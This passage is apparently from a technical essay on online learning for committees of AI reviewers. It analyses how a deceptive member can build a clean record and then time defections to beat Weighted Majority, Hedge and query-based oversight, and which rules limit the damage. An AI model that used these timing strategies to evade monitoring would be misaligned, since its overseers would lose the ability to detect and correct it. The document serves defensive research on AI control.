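The deceptive member defects when its share of the weight is ρ and answers correctly when its share is g(ρ). The strategy uses only these two values. For β = 1/2 and ρ = 1/2, g(ρ) is 1/3.

The deceptive member defects when its share of the weight is ρ. With probability μ the honest member is right, and the deceptive member's share drops to g(ρ). Otherwise both are wrong and its share stays at ρ, so it defects again. At g(ρ), it answers correctly until the honest member errs, which happens with probability 1 − μ in each round. That error restores the deceptive member's share to ρ, and it defects in the next round.

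Let x be the long-run fraction of rounds spent at ρ. Moves down from ρ and up from g(ρ) must be equally frequent in the long run, so

xμ = (1 − x)(1 − μ)

which gives x = 1 − μ. The deceptive member defects in a fraction 1 − μ of rounds, exactly as often as the honest member errs. Their totals in fact never differ by more than one, because the share is ρ when the two counts are equal and g(ρ) when the deceptive member has one more mistake. A comparison of totals would show nothing unusual. The order of the mistakes might, since each time the honest member errs alone, the deceptive member defects in the next round, but the weights do not depend on order.

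The average loss follows from the two cases. When the deceptive member defects, the committee loses 1 if the honest member is also wrong and ρ if it is right, for an average of 1 − μ + μρ. When the deceptive member answers correctly, the committee loses 1 − g(ρ) if the honest member is wrong and nothing otherwise. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

(1 − μ)(1 − μ + μρ) + μ(1 − μ)(1 − g(ρ)) = 1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − g(ρ))

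This is more than 1 − μ because ρ is greater than g(ρ). With μ = 0.9, β = 1/2 and ρ = 1/2, it comes to 0.1 + 0.09 × 1/6 = 0.115. The committee therefore makes about 1,150 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,000 for the honest member alone. The extra loss has the same cause as the 17% excess for alternating members in the previous section.

Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no adaptive plan can push the committee's long-run average loss above 1 − μ², which is 0.19 for μ = 0.9. Their proof uses a partial differential equation for the deceptive member's best plan over long runs, but a simple count gives the same limit. When only the deceptive member is wrong, its share falls from some value ρ to g(ρ), and the committee loses ρ. When only the honest member is wrong, the deceptive member's share rises, and a rise from g(ρ) back to ρ adds 1 − g(ρ) to the committee's loss. Over a long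 run, each fall pairs with a rise between the same two values, except for some left over at the end that add only a bounded amount. Each pair adds 1 + ρ − g(ρ) to the committee's loss but includes only one error by the honest member, so the committee's loss exceeds the honest member's by ρ − g(ρ) per pair. Rounds in which both members are wrong add nothing to this excess.

The number of pairs is limited as well. If the deceptive member defects in a fraction x of rounds, steps down occur in a fraction μx and steps up in at most a fraction (1 − μ)(1 − x). There can be no more pairs than the smaller of these numbers, which is largest when x = 1 − μ and both equal μ(1 − μ). Hence

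average loss ≤ 1 − μ + μ(1 − μ) × (largest possible value of ρ − g(ρ))

up to an amount that vanishes in long runs. Since ρ − g(ρ) is always below 1, the right-hand side is below 1 − μ + μ(1 − μ) = 1 − μ².

For β = 1/2 and equal starting weights, the deceptive member's share can only take values such as 2/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5, and neighbouring values differ by at most 1/6. By this count, the maximum long-run loss is exactly 0.115, which the two-state strategy achieves. The published ceiling of 0.19 could be reached only if a single mistake could move almost all of the weight from one member to the other.

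The gap widens as the penalty gets harsher. With equal starting weights and μ = 0.9, the maximum average loss is 0.137 for β = 0.1 and 0.102 for β = 0.9. Over a limited number of rounds, the best plan can be more complicated, but Etesami and colleagues show how to compute it by working backwards from the last round. In their simulations, the advantage of adaptive plans over fixed ones grew with the length of the run.

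### A learning rate that falls over time

If milder penalties reduce the gain from adapting, a penalty that keeps getting milder should remove that gain. Bayraktar and colleagues propose a learning rate of η = √(8 ln 2 / t) in round t and conclude that the long-run average loss then returns to 1 − μ, the best that any rule can guarantee in this model.

The result depends on how the committee applies the falling learning rate. One version recomputes every weight in each round as e^(−ηL), where L is the member's total number of mistakes so far and η is the current learning rate, so old and new mistakes count equally. The other version multiplies the current weight by e^(−η) after each mistake, using that round's learning rate, so an error in round 100 permanently counts ten times as much as one in round 10,000. With a constant learning rate, the two versions give the same weights.

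Bayraktar and colleagues give the step-by-step version of the update, but the theorem cited in their proof applies to weights computed from the whole record. *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging* (Fang, Harvey and colleagues, 2020) cites Orabona and Pál's result that step-by-step updates with a falling learning rate can have regret that grows in proportion to T, while whole-record updates keep it to order √T.

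A deceptive member can exploit this with a simple fixed plan. Suppose it answers correctly for the first T₀ rounds and then defects in every round. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, penalties that occur at a steady rate up to round t add up to an amount proportional to √t. The deceptive member's lead after the truthful phase is therefore proportional to (1 − μ)√T₀, and by round T₁ its defections have used up an amount proportional to μ(√T₁ − √T₀). The lead runs out when

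μ(√T₁ − √T₀) = (1 − μ)√T₀, so T₁ = T₀/μ²

For μ = 0.9, a truthful phase of 8,100 rounds lets the member defect until round 10,000. The committee makes more than 1,800 mistakes, and in longer runs its average loss approaches 1 − μ² = 0.19. The step-by-step version is worse than the fixed penalty β = 1/2, under which no plan can push the average loss above 0.115 in the long run.

The whole-record version does work. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves that for any learning rate η_t that never increases, the regret after T rounds is at most

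(ln N)/η_T + (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)/8

The proof adapts the one for a constant learning rate. Lowering the rate moves all the weights closer together, and Chernov shows that the inequality used to extend the bound from one round to the next still holds when this happens. With η_t = √(4 ln N / t), the first term of the bound is √(T ln N)/2. The second term is at most the same amount, because the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T. The regret is therefore at most √(T ln N).

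The bound also holds when the deceptive member adapts, and *Robust Online Learning* (2026) relies on this property of such guarantees. In the two-member model, the honest member makes (1 − μ)T mistakes on average, so the committee's expected loss is at most (1 − μ)T + √(T ln 2). For μ = 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,083 mistakes, or 0.108 per round. Over a million rounds, it is at most 0.101 per round. A committee that needs step-by-step updates can use the correction by Fang and colleagues, which mixes a small fraction of the starting weights back in after each update and recovers the same kind of guarantee.

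A falling learning rate also helps when interference is limited. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) studies members whose losses are random, with one member better on average by a fixed margin, while an adversary changes some of the losses. Hedge with a falling rate limits the regret caused by this interference to order √C, where C is the total corruption. A hundred times as much corruption therefore raises this part of the bound only tenfold. Ito proves that no algorithm can improve on the square root.

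### What the remedy leaves to the deceptive member

With whole-record weights and a falling learning rate, the member with fewer mistakes still has more weight. The ratio of a deceptive member's weight to an honest member's is now e^(η(h − d)), and a smaller η brings it closer to 1 but never past it. The earlier plan therefore still works. For μ = 0.9, the deceptive member can answer correctly for 9,000 rounds and defect in the last 1,000, and the committee will follow more than 900 of those defections. The committee's average loss stays close to 0.1, as the theorem guarantees, but almost all of its mistakes fall in the last tenth of the run.

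Rewarding truthful answers does not solve this either. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) studies low-regret rules that give members an incentive to report their beliefs honestly when they might otherwise misreport them to be selected as often as possible. Such rules suit a pollster who wants a forecasting site to keep using its polls. But a deceptive member wants influence so that it can use it later, and it already has an incentive to answer correctly while it builds up weight.

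The committee also cannot distrust a member just because its record is much better than the others'. In the ten-member example, the member with the perfect record may be deceptive, or it may be honest and more capable than the rest. If that member then disagrees with the other nine in seven rounds, the committee makes seven mistakes by following it if it is defecting, or by overruling it if it is right.

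## Does a limit on the number of mistakes limit the harm?

The bounds so far limit the number of mistakes, so they limit total harm only if something else limits the harm each mistake can do. Seven wrong answers in a row might each waste only ten minutes of a reviewer's time, but any one of them could instead let through a change that destroys a company's records.

### When average behaviour is enough

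In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when a bound of this kind is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions", so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. Those periods must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The AI systems must also be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or to seize resources from people, since either would prevent retraining from correcting them.

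In the formal version, ρ is the largest difference that one output can make to expected utility, assuming good behaviour in every later step, and k is the latency, the number of steps before training can take a decision into account. The goal is a total utility within order ρk√T of what an aligned model would achieve. To get this bound, Christiano splits the total shortfall into the losses from single steps. Suppose good behaviour throughout would be worth 100. If the first output reduces that to 98 even with good behaviour afterwards, and the third output reduces it to 97, the losses are 2 and 1. They add up to the total shortfall of 3, and a learner with low regret keeps that sum small.

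Suppose each of a million decisions can cost at most $100, and correction takes 50 decisions. Ignoring constants, ρk√T is 100 × 50 × 1,000, or $5 million, which is 5% of the $100 million at stake. The deceptive member in the previous section could win seven votes in a row after a long perfect record. If every correct answer arrives 50 rounds late, it can win 57 votes before its weight falls too low to win, at a cost of at most $5,700.

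Christiano concedes that the √T bound is proven only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have, and argues informally that something similar should hold for them. Weighted committees don't have this gap, because their proofs assume nothing about how the members work. But Christiano's argument also assumes a perfect measure of utility, and a committee similarly needs correct answers to learn from. Even when every decision is low-stakes, and there are so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days, Christiano notes that the situation can still deteriorate through a thousand tiny changes, none of which people understand. A committee whose reviewers missed each of those changes would record no mistakes.

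### When one mistake can cost C

Suppose a mistake can cost anything up to C. Dividing every loss by C brings it into the range from 0 to 1 that Hedge requires, and multiplying the bound by C turns the result back into harm. The tuned regret bound of √(T ln N / 2) then becomes

excess harm ≤ C·√(T ln N / 2)

For ten members and a million rounds, this allows excess harm equal to about 1,073 catastrophes of size C. That is a good result by the theory's usual standard, because regret per round is only about 0.1% of C and shrinks as the run gets longer. But the total excess harm allowed still grows. In a run 100 times as long, it is ten times as large, even though regret per round falls to a tenth.

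The small-loss bound is much stricter. If the best member's total loss is L, it gives

excess harm ≤ √(2·C·L·ln N) + C·ln N

Suppose an ordinary mistake counts as 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe as 1,000, and the best member makes 10,000 ordinary mistakes in a million rounds but never causes a catastrophe. The bound on the excess harm is then about 9,090 units, equivalent to about nine catastrophes.

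A deceptive member can exploit this allowance because the weights treat a thousand ordinary mistakes as equal to one catastrophe. Suppose nine honest members each make those 10,000 ordinary mistakes and the deceptive member makes none, which gives it a lead worth ten catastrophes. With the penalty tuned for this case, it can win six catastrophic votes in a row against the nine honest members, all of whom vote correctly, and still have the lowest total loss in the committee.

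Giving catastrophes a higher cost reduces the number that the bound allows, but never below ln N, which is 2.3 for ten members. To see where this floor comes from, suppose that only catastrophes count, that one member never votes for one, and that the committee learns after each round which votes were catastrophic. In each round it follows a random member from those with a clean record. If a fraction F of these members votes for a catastrophe, the committee avoids it with probability 1 − F, which is also the fraction of members that keep a clean record. When these probabilities are multiplied over the whole run, the intermediate numbers cancel, leaving

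probability of no catastrophe = (members with a clean record at the end) / N ≥ 1/N

With ten members, the probability of avoiding a catastrophe can be as low as 10%. This happens if nine members each vote for a catastrophe alone, one after another, because 9/10 × 8/9 × … × 1/2 = 1/10. If the run could continue after each catastrophe, the committee would cause 1.93 catastrophes on average.

Other voting rules do better against lone dissenters, but none has a better guarantee in general. In the earlier example of eight members with different strings of three binary digits, suppose a wrong digit means a catastrophe and fair coin tosses decide the true digits. Any rule then survives all three rounds with probability 1/8. A committee that picked one member at random at the start and always followed it would have the same guarantee of 1/N. So if one catastrophe ends the run, learning from the members'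 records doesn't improve the worst-case chance of survival.

### Damage that the comparison leaves out

Regret measures the committee's loss against its members' losses in the rounds that actually occurred. Suppose the committee approves a change in round 1 that destroys a database, and every possible answer in later rounds then incurs a loss of 1. The committee and its members lose the same amount from round 2 onwards, so the regret is at most 1, even though a different answer in round 1 would have avoided the entire loss.

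Standard regret compares a learner's loss with the loss it would have had from different choices if the world had still reacted to its actual ones. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this could never happen. They propose policy regret instead, which compares the committee with a fixed alternative followed from round 1, so that the world reacts to the alternative.

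The proof that policy regret can grow in proportion to T, whatever the learner does, depends only on the learner's first move. With two possible answers, any learner gives at least one of them in round 1 with probability 1/2 or more. The environment assigns a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner gave that answer in round 1, and no loss otherwise. The learner's expected loss is then at least about T/2, while always giving the other answer would have led to no loss. The learner's standard regret is zero whichever answer it gave first.

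A learner can lower its standard regret by doing harm. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action to which the environment always responds with the maximum loss for every option, and then repeats that action. Its regret stops growing because it has made all the alternatives equally bad. In a committee, low regret still rules out persistently following a member with a worse record than another's, so *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) overstates the problem when it denies that standard regret has any natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. But low regret doesn't show that the committee avoided damage that affected every member's record alike.

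Policy regret can be limited if the environment reacts only to the last m choices. Arora and colleagues divide the run into batches, stick to one choice throughout each batch, and update only between batches. After the first m rounds of a batch, choices from earlier batches no longer affect the environment, so the remaining rounds fairly test the current choice. If standard regret grows like √T, this method gives policy regret of order T^(2/3).

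The committee can observe only the consequences of the member it chose, so it needs a bandit algorithm, which learns from that feedback alone. The resulting guarantee is weak. For ten members, a million rounds and m = 10, the bound that Arora and colleagues cite for a standard algorithm of this type allows policy regret of up to about 222,000, or 22% of the rounds. The bounded-memory assumption also excludes the cases that matter most here, which are permanent damage, such as a destroyed database, and deceptive members that can remember everything.

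Christiano's definition of utility avoids the blind spot in a different way, because an output's utility includes all its later consequences. The loss of the database then counts in full in the round that caused it. But this makes ρ, the largest possible loss, enormous, and the bound of order ρk√T grows with it. Irreversible damage therefore either falls outside the comparison or makes the bound too large to be useful.

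### Separate records for high-stakes rounds

If the designers can recognise high-stakes rounds in advance, the committee can keep a separate set of weights for them. In the previous section's example, nine honest members each erred ten times on ordinary inputs and the deceptive member never did. With one set of weights, the deceptive member wins the next seven votes. With separate weights, all ten members have equal weight in the first high-stakes round, so the deceptive member loses nine to one. To win a vote in a later high-stakes round, it must first have made at least four fewer errors than each honest member in such rounds. If there are only 100 of these rounds and honest members err in 1% of them, it will probably never get that lead.

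Separate weights are less practical when the categories overlap, for example if a code change can affect both payments and user data. Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, solve this with time-selection functions. Such a function I gives each round a number I(t) between 0 and 1 that says how much the round counts, and the designers can specify M functions at once. The algorithm keeps a weight for every pair of a member a and a function I:

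weight = β^(a's loss on I − β × committee's loss on I)

In each round, a member's influence is the sum of its weights over all functions, each multiplied by I(t). The committee's own loss appears in the exponent so that a member gains weight when it does clearly better than the committee. Because the committee's loss in a round is the weighted average of its members' losses, these gains never exceed what the other members lose. The total weight starts at NM and never rises, so no single weight can exceed NM. Taking logarithms gives, for every member and every function,

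committee's loss on I ≤ (member's loss on I + ln(NM)/ln(1/β)) / β

Suppose there are ten members and two functions, one for all rounds and one for high-stakes rounds, and some member never errs when the stakes are high. With β = 0.37, the committee makes at most 8.1 mistakes on average in the high-stakes rounds, however many ordinary rounds there are. By contrast, the ordinary regret bound of 1,073 for a million rounds would allow mistakes in all of 100 high-stakes rounds. Increasing the number of functions from two to a thousand raises the limit for each category only from 8.1 to 25. A β of 0.37 would be far too harsh for the ordinary rounds, but Blum and Mansour also give a version with a different β for each function.

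In this scheme, a perfect record on ordinary rounds still has some influence on high-stakes rounds, because the function for all rounds covers those too. The bound limits the damage this influence can do, but fully separate weights are safer if the categories don't overlap.

The functions can depend on the history, so a classifier could rate the stakes of each input before the members vote. Only the ordinary guarantee covers any dangerous input that the classifier misses. If it misses five of 100 dangerous inputs and the deceptive member can tell which, a lead large enough for that member to win seven ordinary votes will win all five. The separate weights also cannot prevent the first catastrophe. If half of the members are wrong in the first high-stakes round, they have no record in such rounds that would have lowered their weights.

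### Influence that members have to earn

Weighted Majority gives a new member a full share of the vote. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises a rule called the influence limiter, which starts every participant with almost no influence. Resnick and Sami designed it for websites that recommend products, where a seller can create fake accounts to promote its own goods.

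Ratings arrive one at a time, and each moves the current prediction of what a user will like. Once the user's own opinion is known, each rater gains credit equal to the error its rating removed, or loses credit equal to the error it added. On the next item, the rule limits how far each rater can move the prediction, so that the damage it could do never exceeds its net credit plus a small allowance of c/n. Each rater can therefore do at most c/n of net damage, and an attacker with n fake accounts can do at most c, however few raters are honest.

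In a committee, the prediction could be the probability that a code change is harmful, with squared error as the loss. Suppose the prediction is 0.50 and a new member with an allowance of 0.01 wants to raise it. If the change is harmless, moving the prediction to 0.51 increases the squared error from 0.25 to about 0.26, so the rule doesn't let the member move it further. If the change is harmful, the same move earns the member a credit of about 0.01, which nearly doubles its allowance. After eight correct answers, each starting from a prediction of 0.50, the member can move the prediction all the way to 1.

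Honest members lose little because of this near-doubling. Resnick and Sami prove that the rule discards at most on the order of log(n/c) information from each honest rater, and that any rule with the same protection must discard this much in the worst case. An honest rater at first looks much like one who guesses at random, so a rule that limits the guesser must also limit the honest rater. It also follows that no useful system can withstand an attacker with unlimited accounts. For an AI committee, the equivalent of fake accounts would be many copies of one deceptive model, and n would have to be at least the number of copies.

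The limiter also makes it harder for a deceptive member to gain influence just by answering correctly and waiting. Under Weighted Majority, such a member gains relative weight whenever an honest member errs, even if the other members' votes had already decided the answer. The limiter gives it credit only for improving the prediction left by earlier members. Once honest members have earned influence, a member that answers after them and agrees gains almost none. However, a member that answers first gets the credit for every easy input.

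The limit applies to net damage, so a deceptive member can make many useful contributions and then use the credit for a single harmful one. Weighting each error by its stakes makes this harder. If one decision matters 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, moving its prediction the wrong way from 0.5 to 1 requires a credit of 750, while correcting an ordinary prediction from 0.5 earns at most 0.25. The member therefore needs at least 3,000 perfect corrections first (ignoring its small allowance). That is a real obstacle, but the guarantee still counts 3,000 small improvements as compensation for one catastrophe, and nobody benefits from that compensation if the catastrophe ends the run.

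Resnick and Sami also measure only the immediate change in the prediction. If a rating misleads later raters, or the algorithm that combines the ratings, their rule doesn't count any resulting harm against the rater who gave it. AI members that read each other's answers before giving their own would be open to the same attack.

### The chance of no catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure performance by the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run instead of by the sum of losses. Let μ_t be the chance that the action chosen in round t avoids a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The learner's overall chance is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. Good rounds can't make up for a bad one, because no factor can exceed 1 and a single zero makes the product zero. The learner can query a mentor, who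 shows what to do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. Total regret must tend to zero as T grows, because regret per round is a poor measure of the risk of a single fatal event.

The learner has to ask the mentor because it cannot safely try an action to see what happens. But Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of these queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret tends to 1, which means that the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe while the mentor is safe.

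Their construction shows how tiny risks add up. The inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk, and a coin toss decides which. The other action has a risk that is 1 in 20,000 at the middle of the section and falls steadily to zero at the edges. A learner that queries 1,000 times in a million rounds gets information about at most 1,000 sections. In the others it can only guess, so it makes at least 450,000 wrong choices on average, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to 11.25, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is at most about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

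A positive result requires some limit on what the learner has to learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn, such as a finite list of candidates. Their algorithm runs a version of Hedge over the candidates and occasionally queries the mentor at random to keep the weights up to date. It also queries the mentor whenever Hedge proposes an action and the current input is too far from every recorded input where the mentor chose that action.

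The second kind of query limits the cost of each mistake. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that using the mentor's action for a similar input adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two inputs. If the learner acts without asking only within a distance r of a suitable recorded input, then

total added risk ≤ (number of mistakes) × L × r

With 100 mistakes, L = 1 and r = 0.0001, the total harm is at most 1%. Limiting the number of mistakes limits the harm here because the distance rule also limits the harm per mistake.

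That rule can require many queries. Having a recorded input within 0.0001 of every possible input takes on the order of 10,000 queries if inputs vary along one dimension from 0 to 1, and 100 million if they vary along two. For ten dimensions and a million rounds, with all constants set to 1, the general theorem's limit on queries is over 10 million, which is more than the number of rounds. Its bound on the added risk is about 7, which guarantees nothing. Both bounds would be meaningful only for extremely long runs.

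A system can easily avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, also require high reward, in environments where some actions make other states permanently unreachable. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to permanent high reward ("Heaven") and the other to permanent low reward ("Hell"). A learner without help cannot tell which is which. Some earlier guarantees would count a learner in Hell as successful, because every action there is equally bad and it is doing as well as it still can.

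The 2025 version of regret starts the learner and the mentor in the same state, then lets each follow its own path. As with policy regret, all the reward the learner loses by reaching a worse state counts as regret. The main theorem shows that both this regret and the number of queries grow more slowly than T. A fixed chance of landing in Hell early on would make regret grow in proportion to T, so here even the usual regret standard rules out such a chance in long runs. The mentor's help makes this guarantee possible despite the negative result by Arora and colleagues.

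The proof builds on the catastrophe guarantee. The learner never observes the risks, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and the guarantee holds for every set of risks that satisfies local generalization. Defining the risks to represent the chances of moving from one state to another therefore extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to keeping up with the mentor.

Both papers depend on a distance measure that puts inputs close together only if they carry similar danger. The 2025 paper gives the example of two X-ray spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres, which usually carry similar risks. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, the distance measure has to treat them as very different. Computer code has many such jumps, since changing one character can turn a command that deletes a temporary folder into one that deletes everything. The learner doesn't need to know L, but it needs a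 reliable way to tell when an input is unfamiliar.

The guarantees also depend on how safe the mentor is. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through a million rounds safely, and a learner with zero regret does no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

Assuming that the mentor's policy is among the candidates means assuming that one committee member always gives the mentor's answer. This is the realizable assumption, with the mentor's choices as the standard of correctness. Under this assumption, a committee can avoid every mistake by using the query rule, which needs no measure of distance. If every member sometimes differs from the mentor, neither the query rule nor these theorems guarantee that the committee will ask before a catastrophe.

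## Can a committee avoid its members' mistakes by asking for help?

Querying at every disagreement fails when every member sometimes errs, because the committee discards each member at its first observed error. If the best member makes at most ℓ errors, the committee can fix this by keeping each member until queries have exposed ℓ + 1 of that member's errors.

### A query rule with an error budget

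In each round, the committee compares the answers of its remaining members. If they all agree, it gives that answer. If they disagree, it queries for the correct answer and records one mistake for each member that was wrong. A member leaves after ℓ + 1 recorded mistakes.

Members that disagree cannot all be right, so every query adds at least one mistake to the record of a remaining member. The best member's record never exceeds ℓ, and each of the other N − 1 members can collect at most ℓ + 1 mistakes before it leaves. Hence

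queries ≤ (N − 1)(ℓ + 1) + ℓ = N(ℓ + 1) − 1

The committee gives a wrong answer only when all remaining members agree on it. The best member always remains, so it is wrong whenever the committee is. Since the best member makes at most ℓ mistakes, the committee also makes at most ℓ.

With ℓ = 0, the limit is the familiar N − 1 queries and no mistakes. For ten members and ℓ = 100, the limits are 1,009 queries and 100 mistakes. The committee cannot reach both limits in the same run, because each of the best member's mistakes occurs either in a query or in a unanimous round, so queries and mistakes together never exceed 1,009. The committee reaches 1,009 queries if its members always err one at a time.

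In the earlier run in which eight members each erred once in 1,000 rounds, ℓ = 1 is enough. The committee queries eight times, keeps all eight members and makes no mistakes.

### What a defection can still achieve

In the earlier example, nine honest members each erred ten times, never two at once, and the deceptive member had a perfect record. Under Weighted Majority, the deceptive member won the next seven votes. Under the query rule with ℓ = 10, the honest members' errors cause 90 queries, and no member exceeds the budget of ten errors. When the deceptive member starts to defect, the other nine disagree with it, and the committee queries each time. Its perfect record gives it no advantage because one dissenter is enough to trigger a query. The committee discards the deceptive member after its eleventh defection.

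This protection requires an honest member that stays within the budget. If only the deceptive member stays within it, the committee may discard all the honest ones, and the deceptive member can then defect up to ℓ times, when it chooses. The theorem still holds, because the deceptive member is the best member. If an honest member stays within the budget, the committee never discards it and errs only when that member is also wrong. A defection then succeeds only in a round where all the remaining honest members give the same wrong answer. The deceptive member cannot cause such a round and can only withhold the dissent that would have triggered a query.

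If the committee learns the truth only from queries, setting the budget too low may lead it to discard every honest member, and nothing then reveals a deceptive survivor's defections. The earlier method of doubling a low guess doesn't apply here because it relies on learning the truth after every round.

Setting the budget too high does less harm than setting it too low. The worst-case limit on queries rises in proportion to ℓ, but the committee still queries only when members disagree. The main drawback is that a bad member stays longer and causes more queries before it leaves.

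### Why no rule can promise fewer than ℓ mistakes

Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that a committee may have to abstain and ask for help an unlimited number of times to make fewer mistakes than its best member, even if it has only one member.

Suppose that member always answers "safe", and the truth may be "unsafe" in up to ℓ rounds. The committee must guarantee at most k mistakes, where k is less than ℓ. The adversary makes the truth "unsafe" when the committee answers "safe", and "safe" when the committee answers "unsafe" or queries. Every answer is therefore wrong, so the committee can answer at most k times and must query in all other rounds. The member has erred at most k times, which is within its budget.

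With ℓ = 5 and k = 4, a run of 10,000 rounds needs at least 9,996 queries. After four mistakes, the committee can never rule out a fifth error by its member. In this setting the committee already learns the truth in every round, so more feedback would not help.

Randomizing lowers the number of queries but does not put a limit on it. Let the committee choose probabilities for "safe", "unsafe" and a query, and let k now limit its expected mistakes. The adversary sees these probabilities but not the random draw. It makes the truth "unsafe" whenever the probability of "safe" is above k/ℓ. This happens fewer than ℓ times, since ℓ such rounds would push the expected mistakes above k. In every other round the truth is "safe", and the committee puts a probability of at least 1 − k/ℓ on "unsafe" and a query together. Answering "unsafe" is a mistake in those rounds, so its probabilities can add up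 to at most k over the whole run. The rest must go to queries:

expected queries ≥ (1 − k/ℓ)(T − ℓ + 1) − k

For ℓ = 5, k = 4 and 10,000 rounds, this is about 1,995 queries. A committee that answers "safe" with probability 0.8 and otherwise queries nearly matches this, averaging 2,000 queries and at most four mistakes. Reducing the expected mistakes from five to four therefore requires a query in about a fifth of all rounds, however long the run.

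### Accepting more mistakes to save queries

If the committee may make k ≥ ℓ mistakes and learns the truth after every round, Zhang and Chaudhuri give a limit that does not depend on T. Their algorithm considers each possible response, works out the largest number of further mistakes and queries that an adversary could then force, and chooses the response with the smallest number. It makes at most k mistakes, and the number of rounds in which it either errs or queries is at most

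e(k + 1)·N^(1/(k + 1 − ℓ))

The proof counts the sequences of correct answers that an adversary must keep possible. Let S(t, k) be the smallest number of sequences that allows it to force t rounds of error or query on a committee with k mistakes left. In the next round, the adversary needs one truth to reveal if the committee queries, after which k mistakes remain. It also needs the opposite truth in reserve, because otherwise the committee could answer safely. If the committee answers and is wrong, k − 1 mistakes remain. So

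S(t, k) ≥ S(t − 1, k) + S(t − 1, k − 1)

With no mistakes left, the adversary needs at least t + 1 sequences. Binomial coefficients follow the same recursion, so S(t, k) is at least C(t, ≤ k + 1), the number of ways to choose at most k + 1 items from t.

The error budget limits how many sequences are possible. Choosing the best member and the rounds in which it errs determines the whole sequence, which leaves at most N·C(t, ≤ ℓ) sequences. The adversary can therefore force t rounds only if

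C(t, ≤ k + 1) ≤ N·C(t, ≤ ℓ)

If k is less than ℓ, this is true for every t, which fits the impossibility result. If k is at least ℓ, the left side eventually grows faster and limits t. The published step from this inequality to the closed formula omits a factor of e^ℓ, but solving the inequality directly gives smaller numbers than the formula for ten members and ℓ = 5:

| Mistakes allowed, k | Mistakes plus queries, by the formula | Mistakes plus queries, solved directly |
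|---|---|---|
| 5 | 163 | 63 |
| 6 | 60 | 24 |
| 7 | 47 | 18 |
| 8 | 44 | 17 |

The elementary rule, with at most five mistakes and a total of 59, does slightly better than either figure for k = 5. Allowing a sixth mistake cuts the total to 24, and allowing more saves little. The saving is larger for ℓ = 100, where allowing 110 mistakes instead of 100 cuts the total from 1,009 to fewer than 230.

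For routine work, ten extra mistakes may be acceptable in exchange for nearly 800 fewer queries. If a member is deceptive, the tradeoff is worse than it looks from these counts. To save queries, the committee must sometimes answer even though a remaining member disagrees, so some of its mistakes may be defections that an honest member objected to.

### What disagreement costs in a long run

These limits are fixed only if ℓ is. Suppose each of N members errs independently with probability p in every round. With two possible answers, the members agree only if all are right or all are wrong, so

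probability of disagreement = 1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N

Ten members that each err independently in 1% of rounds will disagree in about 956 of 10,000 rounds. This is close to the worst case of 1,009 because members seldom err in the same round, so each query exposes only about 1.05 mistakes on average. The committee makes almost no mistakes, since all ten members would have to err at once.

Each member errs about 100 times in such a run, so ℓ = 100 would discard about half the members by the end. Raising ℓ to 130 would keep nearly all of them and increase the worst case to 1,309 queries. In a run of a million rounds, each member errs about 10,000 times and the committee queries about 95,600 times. With a perfect member, the queries would eventually stop. Here, the fraction of rounds that need a reviewer doesn't fall with experience, because the members are all equally good and the committee has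 nothing to learn about them.

Adding members makes disagreement more frequent. A hundred members with the same error rate disagree in 63% of rounds. Lowering the error rate reduces disagreement in proportion, so ten members that each err in 0.1% of rounds disagree in only 1%.

A low query rate alone doesn't show whether the members are reliable or fail together, since either can reduce disagreements. Suppose half of each member's errors are common to all ten members and the rest are independent. The committee then queries in only about 4.9% of rounds, but it makes about 50 undetected mistakes in 10,000 rounds.

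The committee can avoid most of its queries by ignoring a lone dissenter. With ten independent members that each err in 1% of rounds, it would query in about 43 of every 10,000 rounds instead of 956, because two or more members rarely err together. The guarantee then needs two members that stay within the budget of ℓ mistakes. Whenever the committee errs with at most one dissenter, at least one of those two members is also wrong, so the committee makes at most 2ℓ mistakes. A lone defector is now outvoted without causing a query, but so is a lone honest member that spots a problem, whom the elementary rule is meant to protect.

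### When only checks reveal the truth

The elementary rule uses only the answers that its queries reveal. Weighted committees, and the algorithm that trades mistakes for queries, also learn from their own mistakes, so someone must check every answer. *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) studies a forecaster that sees the truth only if it asks and may not ask often. It asks after answering, so it can check the answer it gave but can't prevent a mistake in that round.

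A weighted committee can audit each round with probability q, update its weights only after an audit, and divide each observed loss by q. The division makes the estimated losses correct on average. For example, with q = 0.1, each observed mistake counts as ten.

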